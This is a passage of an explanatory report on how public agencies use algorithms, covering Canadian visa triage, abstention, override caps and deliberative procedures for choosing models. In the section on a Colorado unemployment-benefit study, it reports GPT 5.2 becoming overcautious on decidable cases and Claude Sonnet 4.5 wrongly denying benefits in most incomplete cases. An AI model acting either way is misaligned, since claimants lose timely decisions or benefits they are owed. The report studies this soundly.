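Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for its minister, states that the department's automated systems can approve some applications or parts of them, but cannot refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse it.

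The department introduced the system in 2018 for visitor visa applications from China and India. IRCC (2022) announced the system's extension to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes how the early version worked. Rules written by experienced officers send complex applications, such as those with signs of criminality, to an officer. Rules that an algorithm learned from past applications then sort the rest into three tiers. The system approves the eligibility of applicants in tier 1, who might include returning visitors with a good travel history. Officers judge eligibility in the other two tiers. They also check every applicant, including those in tier 1, on security and criminal grounds, and make the final decision.

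Suppose 10,000 people apply and 8,000 of them qualify. Officers wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the qualified people they assess, so without the model they wrongly refuse 800. If the model approves 5,000 of the qualified people, officers assess only the other 3,000 and wrongly refuse 300, which is 500 fewer than without the model.

The remaining 300 are officers' errors, but the model influences who suffers them. If it approves 60 per cent of qualified applicants from one country and 20 per cent from another, officers who treat both groups alike will still wrongly refuse 4 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second.

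The model also changes which applications officers see. In the example, 80 per cent of all applicants qualify, but only 60 per cent of those left for officers do. If this made officers suspicious enough to refuse more than about 27 per cent of the qualified people they saw, there would be more wrong refusals than without the model. The department trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department's impact assessment also states that officers don't see the system's rules or its analysis of a file. But an officer who is asked to judge eligibility could still guess that the system had not approved the file.

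There is little evidence on whether officers react this way. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each application. She argues that they look for reasons to refuse a file flagged as high-risk. But she has seen such risk language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases.

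The department's main quality check covers only approvals. Each day, officers judged 10 per cent of tier 1 applications without knowing that the system had approved them, and Nalbandian reports that they agreed with the system 99 per cent of the time up to February 2020. This is good evidence that the system rarely approved people whom officers would have refused, but it doesn't show how many people in the other tiers the system should have approved.

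Yameena Ansari, another lawyer whom New Canadian Media interviewed, said those people wait longer, at a minimum, and have no formal way to challenge how the system sorted them. Das and colleagues found applicants on Reddit comparing bank balances and waiting times to work out how the department decides. One said a friend could not get a transit visa for a four-hour layover, partly because the officer thought his funds were too low. The posts show that applicants are confused, but they don't show whether the sorting contributed to any refusal or delay.

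Approve-only automation suits visitor visas because one person's approval doesn't use up another's place, but it would work badly for the university with 100 places. The agency also has to be right about which outcome is safe. Closing a report of child abuse without a visit may be a relief to the parents, but it can leave a child in danger.

### Abstaining when a file is incomplete

Under abstention, a model withholds its output and passes the case to a person. It may do this because the file lacks a fact the decision depends on. Suppose a worker in Colorado quits after the employer cuts their pay from $35 to $25 an hour. Their right to unemployment benefit depends partly on whether they objected and whether the employer cut other workers' pay too. If the file contains neither fact, an adjudicator should ask about them before deciding.

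Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested whether AI systems would do the same. With help from Colorado's labour department, they wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefit and left out critical facts in 56 per cent of them. They gave four AI systems the relevant law and the state's guidance for adjudicators. An answer to an incomplete case counted as correct only if the system recognised that it couldn't yet decide.

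With a short prompt, the systems did well on complete cases but averaged only 15 per cent on incomplete ones. The researchers then gave three of them detailed instructions, including one to withhold a decision if critical information was missing.

| System | Complete cases, short prompt | Incomplete cases, short prompt | Complete cases, detailed instructions | Incomplete cases, detailed instructions |
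|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | Not tested | Not tested |

The instructions helped, but GPT 5.2 became so cautious that it did worse on cases it could have decided. With the short prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not cautious enough and denied benefits in 68 per cent of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

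The researchers' own method, SPEC, first lists what the law and guidance require, then checks each requirement against the file. In a separate review, it decides whether any gap could change the outcome. If so, it names the missing facts and makes no decision. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPEC got 89 per cent of complete cases right and the same share of incomplete ones. When the researchers merged the review with the checking step, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70 per cent.

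In 1,000 claims with the same mix, 560 would be incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the short prompt would decide about 515 of them too early, compared with about 62 for SPEC. With SPEC, however, staff would have to find the missing facts in the other 498. Afane and colleagues describe fact-finding as the main bottleneck in unemployment claims, so an agency that adopted SPEC might not save much staff time.

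The test cases were also tidier than real files, because the researchers created the gaps by deleting facts from complete cases, while real claimants and employers give vague or conflicting accounts. Newer models have since surpassed the four systems, so the low scores may be out of date. An agency could test the model it plans to use in the same way, by deleting facts from its own training cases.

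### Abstaining when the model is unsure

A file can be complete and still leave the model unsure. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, consider systems that measure this with entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the model's estimated probability of an outcome, such as a new offence. H is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. If an agency withholds a prediction whenever its H is above 0.72, officials don't see any where p is between about 0.2 and 0.8.

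Using the same threshold for everyone can affect groups differently. Models tend to be less certain about groups with less data about them, so members of those groups are more likely to get a decision from an official working without the model, who may be slower and less consistent.

Suppose 10 per cent of predictions are uncertain for a large group and 40 per cent for a small one. If officials make 5 more errors per 100 uncertain cases when they can't see the prediction, abstention adds 0.5 errors per 100 people in the large group and 2 in the small group. If they make 5 fewer errors, the small group benefits four times as much per person as the large group. The argument that abstention harms small groups is therefore strongest where the model's uncertain predictions still help officials. Longer waits can be a disadvantage in either case.

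Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that abstention could fail this test because agencies have less discriminatory alternatives. For example, they could correct the model's probabilities for each group or use "selective friction", in which officials always see the prediction, with a yellow warning flag when it is uncertain. Everyone then goes through the same process.

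The authors consider friction legally safer but don't claim to know whether it improves decisions. An official might see a flag on a favourable prediction and refuse the person anyway. As a reason for doubt, the authors cite the finding by Angelova and colleagues that most overrides are no better than chance. They describe it as evidence about lenders, but it came from bail judges, so it bears less directly on their credit example than they suggest.

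Neither abstention nor a warning flag helps when a model is confident and wrong, because the entropy is then low.

### Showing a recommendation only where it helps

Withholding a recommendation can also make sense when it contains useful information. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models an official who treats a recommendation as a default with a penalty for departing from it. Let J be the loss from jailing a defendant who would have caused no trouble, and R the loss from releasing one who misses court or commits a crime. The judge should release a defendant when the probability of trouble is at most J / (J + R), by the same threshold rule as for restaurant visits.

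Now suppose the algorithm recommends jail. As in Albright's explanation of bail decisions, a judge who releases the defendant anyway faces a personal cost, D, if it goes badly. The judge then releases the defendant only if the probability is no higher than

J / (J + R + D)

If J is 1 and R is 3, the judge should release anyone with a probability of 25 per cent or less. If D is also 3, the judge's limit falls to about 14 per cent. The judge jails defendants between the two limits for fear of blame, even when the judge has good reason to think they should go free.

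Suppose 100 defendants have an average risk of causing trouble of 30 per cent, just high enough for the algorithm to recommend jail. Each released defendant who causes trouble counts as 3 units of harm, and each defendant jailed needlessly counts as 1. After speaking to the defendants, the judge correctly sees that 50 have a risk of 20 per cent and 50 a risk of 40 per cent. Without a recommendation, the judge releases the first 50, of whom 10 cause trouble, and jails the other 50, 30 of them needlessly. The total harm is 30 + 30 = 60 units. With the recommendation, the judge jails all 100, 70 of them needlessly, and the total harm rises to 70 units.

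The answer would change for 100 defendants whose risk seemed to the judge to be 20 per cent but was actually 80 per cent, which only the algorithm could detect. Releasing them would produce a loss of 240, compared with 20 if the judge followed a recommendation to jail them. The agency should therefore show the recommendation in such clear cases and consider withholding it in close ones.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can be worse than none, and that adding a neutral "don't know" response can fix this. With the right thresholds, an official given this third response does at least as well as the official or the algorithm would alone. The proof assumes that officials know what each response implies about the risk, and that the neutral one adds no personal penalty. They also show that withholding mid-range risk scores can improve decisions, even though it gives officials less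 information.

This result is theoretical and has not been tested on real officials. To apply it, an agency would need to know how strongly its staff fear departing from a recommendation and what information they have that the model lacks. The agency might do better to reduce D directly, for example by promising not to discipline officials for a bad outcome if they recorded a sound reason for their decision.

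The theory also conflicts with the case for selective friction, under which officials would see every close recommendation. A yellow flag might ease an official's fear of blame enough for them to depart from the recommendation, or it might have no effect on that fear. An agency could find out by randomly choosing whether the official in each close case sees the recommendation without a flag, with a flag, or not at all. It could then compare errors and waiting times, including for smaller groups.

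### Limiting the number of overrides

An agency can also let staff override the model only a fixed number of times. This limits the damage from bad overrides and gives staff a reason to save their overrides for the cases that matter most. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out in *Budgeting Discretion* that an official with K overrides to use over T periods should use one only when the gain is at least as large as the expected benefit of saving it for later.

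Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two cases to come. In each case, an override has a 50 per cent chance of helping, and gains 10 on average when it does. Saving the override for the second case is worth 5 on average. If every useful override gains about 10, the caseworker should use it in the first case where it would help.

But suppose nine in ten useful overrides gain 2 and the tenth gains 82, perhaps because it gets a family away from immediate danger. The average is still 10, so saving the override is still worth 5. The caseworker should now override in the first case only for a gain of 82. This raises the expected gain over the two cases from 7.5 to 8.85.

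Multiplying all the gains by 1,000 would not change the caseworker's choices, because the value of waiting would also be multiplied by 1,000. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides, for a broad family of gain distributions. The timing of overrides depends on how unequal the gains are. Waiting is worthwhile when a few gains are very large, but acting early is better when the gains are similar.

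The researchers compared the theory with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override and no formal cap. The researchers trained a small decision tree to reproduce the caseworkers' usual choices and counted departures from it as overrides.

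Those departures varied with the supply of places. When 4.4 more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19 per cent lower. The odds of any departure were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Caseworkers may use their discretion early in the week, or harder cases may build up over the weekend. The paper treats the link with free places as a check that the theory is consistent with practice, but the data can't show whether a cap improves decisions.

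The theory also assumes that caseworkers can see how much each override would help, which the bail and Swedish studies give reason to doubt. A cap on overrides does the most harm when the model is faulty. Suppose a caseworker at the disability agency handles 100 cases a month and may override 5. If the model makes 6 errors, a perfect caseworker can correct all but one. If a fault raises the number to 18, the caseworker has to leave 13 uncorrected. An applicant whose case comes up on the 28th may also be left with a wrong decision because the caseworker used the last override on the 20th.

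The agency can reduce the first problem by using the cap as an alarm. If many caseworkers run out of overrides by the tenth of the month, the agency should lift the cap and look for a fault.

### Which cases count as easy

Splitting renewals from first claims nearly removed the disability agency's trade-off because the fault tripled the error rate for both. If the same 12,000 extra errors all fell in renewals, perhaps after a change in the renewal rules, the model would be wrong in 22 per cent of renewals. The average loss would then be £275.52 with the split and £272.80 if the model decided everything, so keeping first claims with staff would give no protection against this fault.

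The risk is greater when the model decides which cases are easy, because one fault can then affect both the sorting and the decisions. The fault at the Allegheny child protection hotline made many of the displayed scores too low. If the county had automatically closed low-scoring reports, some reports about children in danger would have been treated as easy cases, and the workers who noticed that something was wrong might never have looked at them. It is safer to sort cases by facts that staff can check without the model, such as the type of claim or whether a document is missing.

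Deciding which cases are easy also means judging the stakes. Nalbandian reports that the Canadian department chose visitor visas for its pilot partly because refusing one matters less than refusing permanent residence, but points out that someone hoping to visit a dying relative might disagree. According to IRCC, by spring 2021 the department was also automating some approvals for spouses and partners applying from within Canada. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists a temporary programme for Ukrainians in which the system also made the final approval.

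An agency can test where it has drawn the line by checking cases on both sides. The Canadian department's blind checks would show whether the system had begun to approve people whom officers would refuse. To see whether the line is too cautious, the department could measure how often officers approve the applications that the system passes to them. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* gives no figure for this, and for one such tool it states only that officers approve the majority. If officers approve 97 in 100 of the medium-complexity cases, many of those applicants are probably waiting for a review they don't need. If they approve 60 in 100, letting the system approve more of these cases would be much riskier.

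## Procedures and rules for making the choice

An agency can rule out every option that violates a right, calculate the losses from the rest and still find that no option is clearly best. The disability agency might have to choose between a model that makes fewer mistakes and one whose reasons applicants can follow. A manager could assign a numerical value to clear reasons and include it in the calculation, but applicants who disagreed with that value would have no reason to accept the result.

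### Values without a common scale

Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. A simple test supports this odd-sounding idea. If the two models were equally good, making the first slightly more accurate would make it the better one. But someone who finds the choice hard usually still finds it hard after that change, which suggests that the models were not equally good to begin with. (A sceptic could reply that one model is better and the person just doesn't know which.)

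The agency could toss a coin, but de Fine Licht thinks important public decisions need reasons that the people affected could accept. A series of random choices can also leave the agency with a worse model. Suppose its current model is 74 per cent accurate and scores 6 out of 10 for clarity. The agency replaces it with one that is 68 per cent accurate and scores 9 for clarity, then replaces that with one that is 72 per cent accurate and scores 5. Each swap is defensible if accuracy and clarity have no common scale, but the final model is worse than the first on both.

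### De Fine Licht's procedure

De Fine Licht proposes a procedure that uses analysis to remove the clearly bad options and leaves the choice among the rest to public deliberation. The agency first defines each value and how to measure it. It then asks what purpose each value serves, because some apparent conflicts disappear once this is clear. For example, an agency may want a transparent model only so that people can challenge its decisions, and there may be another way to let them do so.

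Next, the agency applies three tests:

- **Dominance:** drop any option that is worse than another on some count and better on none.
- **Supervaluationism:** where a value is vague, drop any option that does worse on every reasonable reading of it. The agency doesn't have to agree on what "fairness" means if one model is less fair in every sense.
- **Maximality:** keep any option that isn't clearly worse than some other, without trying to find the best.

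De Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, give the example of a city that has to allocate scarce public housing. It could use a highly accurate model that draws on official records and social media, a simpler model that uses only records people have agreed to share, or a transparent points system, which treats groups equally but is the least accurate of the three. It could also keep its first-come, first-served queue. The tests first rule out the queue, because it is worse on accuracy and equality, and then the complex model, because it uses data without consent. They don't settle the choice between the simpler model and the points system.

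The outcome depends heavily on which values the city lists. If the city had also counted how easily people can understand the system, it might have kept the queue, because a queue is one of the simplest rules.

De Fine Licht and Folland add a principle that can settle some conflicts. They argue that the reason to avoid a harm is stronger than the reason to provide an equally large benefit. Wrongly taking away one person's grant would then count for more than an equally large gain for somebody else. But they give less weight to a harm that would have happened anyway. If staff would have made the same mistake, the model's error counts for less, so to apply the principle an agency needs to know which errors its staff would make.

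Before deliberation, the agency looks for technical changes that would reduce the remaining conflicts. It then publishes the options and invites the people they affect to discuss them, including groups that such processes usually leave out. Participants have to give reasons that others could accept, such as evidence or a legal duty, and the agency teaches them enough about the technology to take part. A vote can settle any remaining disagreements. Afterwards, people can appeal the choice, the agency reviews it regularly, and an oversight body checks that the agency has followed the rules.

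### The procedure applied to the Swedish tool

For the Swedish employment service, de Fine Licht takes most of his values from an official statement of principles for Swedish agencies, which includes legality, democracy, objectivity and efficiency. He adds the agency's duty to prioritize people furthest from work.

The tool's neural network, whose workings are hard to follow, was 68 per cent accurate. A linear model, which adds up weighted factors, was 66 per cent accurate and easier to explain. De Fine Licht points out that even two percentage points could matter across hundreds of thousands of decisions. In 200,000 decisions, the difference would affect 4,000 people.

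The second test doesn't separate the models either, because the network is better on every reading of accuracy and the linear model is better on every reading of legal justification. De Fine Licht then suggests that the network may fail the third test, since two points of accuracy don't make up for its weaknesses on legality and democracy. He admits this isn't clear-cut. The conclusion also depends on a judgement about how much accuracy is worth giving up for legality, which is the sort of question the procedure was meant to leave for deliberation.

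Fairness is a better example of a conflict that analysis can't settle. Berman and colleagues report the agency's test results on past cases. Among jobseekers still out of work after six months, the tool had recommended support for 87 per cent of those with disabilities and 62 per cent of those without. Among those who had found work, the researchers estimate that it had recommended support for roughly 79 and 28 per cent. The tool therefore missed a larger share of the people without disabilities who needed help, and recommended needless help to a larger share of the people with disabilities who didn't need it.

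A tool with the same error rates for two groups can still make recommendations that are wrong more often for one of them. Suppose 80 in 100 people in one group need support and 50 in 100 in another, and in both groups the tool finds 80 per cent of those who need it and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest. It flags 68 people in the first group, of whom 4 don't need support, and 50 in the second, of whom 10 don't. A recommendation for support is therefore wrong about 6 per cent of the time in the first group and 20 per cent in the second. Someone has to decide whether equal error rates matter more than equally reliable recommendations.

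De Fine Licht would give that decision to a committee of jobseekers, caseworkers, lawyers, technical experts, unions and employers, with public hearings and published minutes. The committee would also decide how uncertain the model's recommendation must be before a person reviews it. The agency had no such arrangement when it launched the tool, so his example shows how the procedure would organise the choice but provides no evidence that it would lead to a better one.

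Arbetsförmedlingen meets part of de Fine Licht's publicity condition. Its web page *How we assess how quickly you can get a job* tells jobseekers that the agency uses a statistical tool and that a long time on the register counts as a sign of being further from work. The condition also requires the agency to publish why it chose this model over the alternatives.

### Whether the accuracy figures are comparable

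The agency may not have needed to choose between accuracy and clarity. It had also tried a model that combines a decision tree with six linear models, and it reached 74 per cent. If the three figures are comparable, this model beats the network on both accuracy and clarity, so the network fails the dominance test. De Fine Licht mentions this model only later, when he discusses technical changes, after finding that neither of the other two dominates. An agency should list all its available models before eliminating any.

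The details that Berman and colleagues give make the comparison doubtful:

| Model | Reported accuracy | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, in use | 68% | Whether a person will have a job in six months |
| Linear model | 66% | How long a person will be unemployed |
| Decision tree with six linear models | 74% | How long a person will be unemployed |

The network's score also reflects a limit on how many people the tool could recommend for support. In the agency's test, 82 of every 100 jobseekers were still out of work after six months and so counted as needing support. Random recommendations would have been right for 57. If s is the share of people recommended for support, then

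0.82s + 0.18(1 − s) = 0.57

which gives an s of about 0.61. With support for only 61 people, even a perfect tool would have missed 21 of the 82 who needed it, so it could not have scored above 79 per cent. The network's 68 per cent is halfway between guessing and perfection. A tool that recommended support for everybody would have scored 82 per cent without distinguishing between any of them.

A score of 74 per cent on a different task could therefore be much better than the network's 68 or no better, depending on what guessing would have scored. Berman and colleagues conclude that a simpler model might do as well as the network or better. That possibility justifies a proper comparison, but it hasn't been established. The agency could settle the question by testing all three models on the same recent jobseekers, with the same outcome and the same number of places.

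If the 74 per cent model still outperformed the network, neither accuracy nor clarity would be a reason to keep the network. The agency would still have to choose between that model and the single linear one, which is simpler but less accurate.

De Fine Licht nevertheless suggests there could be compelling reasons to keep a less accurate network. Neural networks have outperformed linear models elsewhere, and the Swedish government has told its agencies to adopt AI, which simple models might not count as. The first point is a reason to keep testing networks, but not to use one that has done worse on this task. The second is a poor reason to accept lower accuracy, because a jobseeker doesn't benefit from a worse recommendation just because it came from AI. De Fine Licht doesn't insist on either point, and later writes that his procedure might have led to choosing the 74 per cent model.

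### Who decides and who has to prove what

Some approaches give more definite answers than de Fine Licht's because they specify in advance who decides or which side must produce the evidence.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the required human involvement on a decision's impact level, which depends on how serious and lasting its effects could be. The 2021 version, which Green surveyed, required federal agencies using a high-risk system to involve a person during the process and have a person make the final decision. The government has since revised the directive, so its details may have changed. An advantage of such a rule is that an agency can apply it without knowing the model's error rate, but the rule sets only the model's official role, not how much the model influences the final decision.

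According to Green, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges should use risk scores only if the scores don't change their decisions. This is an extreme example of avoiding the question of influence. A score that changes no decisions has no purpose, so a useful rule has to state how much the score should influence decisions.

Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, the agency has to publish a written justification and win approval through a public review. It first checks whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban police facial recognition, for example, because he thinks it would be unjust even if it were more accurate.

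For uses that pass, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and whether the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes. Trustworthiness requires rigorous tests and access to the code and training data. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the decision-making. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the two mixed cases, people decide unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency has to test any combination of people and an algorithm before adopting it, starting with experiments on laypeople.

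Coglianese, a law professor, wrote *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. He starts from the faults of the present system, arguing that officials already rely on "human algorithms", which can be as opaque and biased as digital ones. Under his framework, officials first check that a task suits machine learning, which means it has a clear objective, many repeated decisions and plenty of data. They then ask whether the model would improve outcomes, and what legal and public-acceptance risks it would bring.

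The disability agency, with its estimated 30 per cent chance of a faulty model, shows how far apart these approaches are.

| Approach | Who makes the choice | What the agency would probably do for now |
|---|---|---|
| De Fine Licht | A committee, after analysis | Deliberate, since each option is better than the others in some respect |
| Canada's directive | The government, through a general rule | Use staff alone or have the model advise, if losing a grant counts as high-impact |
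| Green | The agency, with public approval | Use staff alone until tests support the model |
| Coglianese | Agency officials | Let the model decide, if the law allows it and the 30 per cent estimate is sound |

The last answer comes from comparing expected error rates. The model's is 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 18% = 9.6%, lower than the staff's 12%. But the comparison is only as reliable as the estimated 30% chance that the model's error rate is 18%, and that estimate may be little more than a guess.

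Green's rule doesn't rely on the guess, but staff continue to make 12,000 wrong decisions a year while the agency gathers its evidence. He replies that agencies have other ways to reform, so rejecting an algorithm doesn't mean leaving everything else as it is. His burden of proof makes most sense where mistakes do lasting harm and the agency can start testing at once. Where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, a long approval process could do more harm than the errors it prevents.

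### Widening a model's authority in stages

An agency can also give a model authority in stages and decide beforehand what results would lead the agency to reduce that authority.

The disability agency could begin with silent running, in which the model processes live applications but staff don't see its output. Auditors then check 200 randomly chosen decisions. A sound model would make about 12 mistakes and a faulty one about 36. If the agency agrees to continue only when the auditors find 22 or fewer, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of rejecting a sound model and less than a 1 per cent chance of accepting a faulty one.

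The agency then needs a randomised pilot, in which staff see the model's output in half the cases, to learn how they respond to it. The table of losses assumed that a sound model's advice would cut the error rate from 12 to 8 per cent. The agency would have to audit about 900 decisions in each half to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop that large. With 200 in each, it could easily mistake a chance difference for an improvement.

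If the pilot succeeds, the agency can give all staff the model's advice in all but a small, random share of cases. It can use those cases to keep measuring the model's influence and to check whether staff can still decide well without the advice.

In the last stage, the model makes the decisions, perhaps starting with renewals. On the earlier cost figures, letting it decide every case stops being worthwhile once its error rate passes about 12.5 per cent. The agency could therefore audit 200 decisions a month, investigate if it finds more than 18 errors, and return the model to an advisory role if it finds more than 25. A sound model would trigger a needless investigation once every two or three years. If the model were faulty, the first audit would have about a 97 per cent chance of finding more than 25 errors.

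The agency should set these limits before it sees any results, because a manager who has already promised the savings to the finance ministry may dismiss 26 errors as bad luck. The agency also has to keep enough caseworkers to make the decisions if the model goes back to only advising them.

Sweden expanded the programme in stages, but the tool had the most authority at the start, when Arbetsförmedlingen knew least about how well it worked. The agency launched Prepare and Match in 32 municipalities in March 2020 and extended it to the whole country by the end of 2021. More than 70,000 jobseekers received support through it in 2022. Caseworkers needed approval to override the first version of the tool and gained more freedom only in 2023. The tool also reversed some recommendations near its thresholds at random, so that the agency could study the effects of support. This was a sensible design,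 but Berman and colleagues found no published results from it.

The Canadian immigration department comes closer. It started its automatic visa approvals with two countries, had officers check a sample of them blind, and only later extended the system to the rest of the world. A complete example would also include a limit set in advance, such as the rate of disagreement between officers and the system at which the department would stop approving visas automatically.

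### Objections to relying on procedures

Procedures can become formalities, as a second signature did at the US veterans' department. De Fine Licht would have the Swedish agency hold monthly reviews of overrides, publish annual reports and keep an "ethical audit trail" of its choices, but the agency could do all that and change nothing. A procedure is harder to ignore if it can stop a tool. Under Green's proposal, an agency can't use an algorithm without approval, and under staged use, a bad audit automatically reduces the model's authority. The public can also check how often a review body rejects a tool. If it has approved 40 tools out of 40, either the tools are excellent or the reviews are not thorough. De Fine Licht and Folland accept that systems with a negligible effect on people's well-being need less scrutiny, which lets reviewers concentrate on the systems that matter more.

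A second objection is that a trade-off between two properties of a model need not be a trade-off between values. Accuracy matters to jobseekers if it gets them better help, but Rambjer shows that even a perfect forecast of unemployment may not do that. Clarity matters if it lets people understand and challenge decisions, and an agency can sometimes provide it without losing accuracy. Denmark's employment service used a decision tree with only five variables, which a caseworker could show to a jobseeker in full. The tree assigned an 83 per cent risk of future unemployment to anyone who wasn't confident of finding work, whatever their other answers.

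The second step of De Fine Licht's procedure, which is to ask which deeper values are at stake, addresses this. But he moves through that step too quickly in his Swedish example when he treats two points of accuracy as a gain in efficiency before anyone has shown that they would help more people into work. An agency should have to say who would benefit from a better score, and how, before it gives up anything else to get one.

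The hardest objection is that a committee of caseworkers, experts and jobseekers may not have the right to choose, however carefully it deliberates, because voters didn't elect it and can't remove it. A legislature should decide whether people with disabilities have priority for support, and whether an agency may use citizenship to select people for investigation. Kentucky's bail recommendations, for example, came from the state legislature.

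De Fine Licht would involve elected officials in high-level policy and have department heads and frontline managers apply it. This division is reasonable if legislators settle the conflicts they create. The Swedish employment service, for example, has a duty to put the people at greatest risk first and a duty to raise employment. When the two conflict, the agency makes a political choice each time it moves a threshold. It could publish how many people each threshold would help under either aim and ask the government to choose.

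Approval by elected politicians doesn't make a system safe. Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt on a proposal that left out the legal problems, and a law passed by the Dutch parliament helped ruin families over small errors. Legislators therefore need to see the error rates and legal advice before they vote. People also need courts and appeals that can correct a decision even when a government has approved the system behind it.
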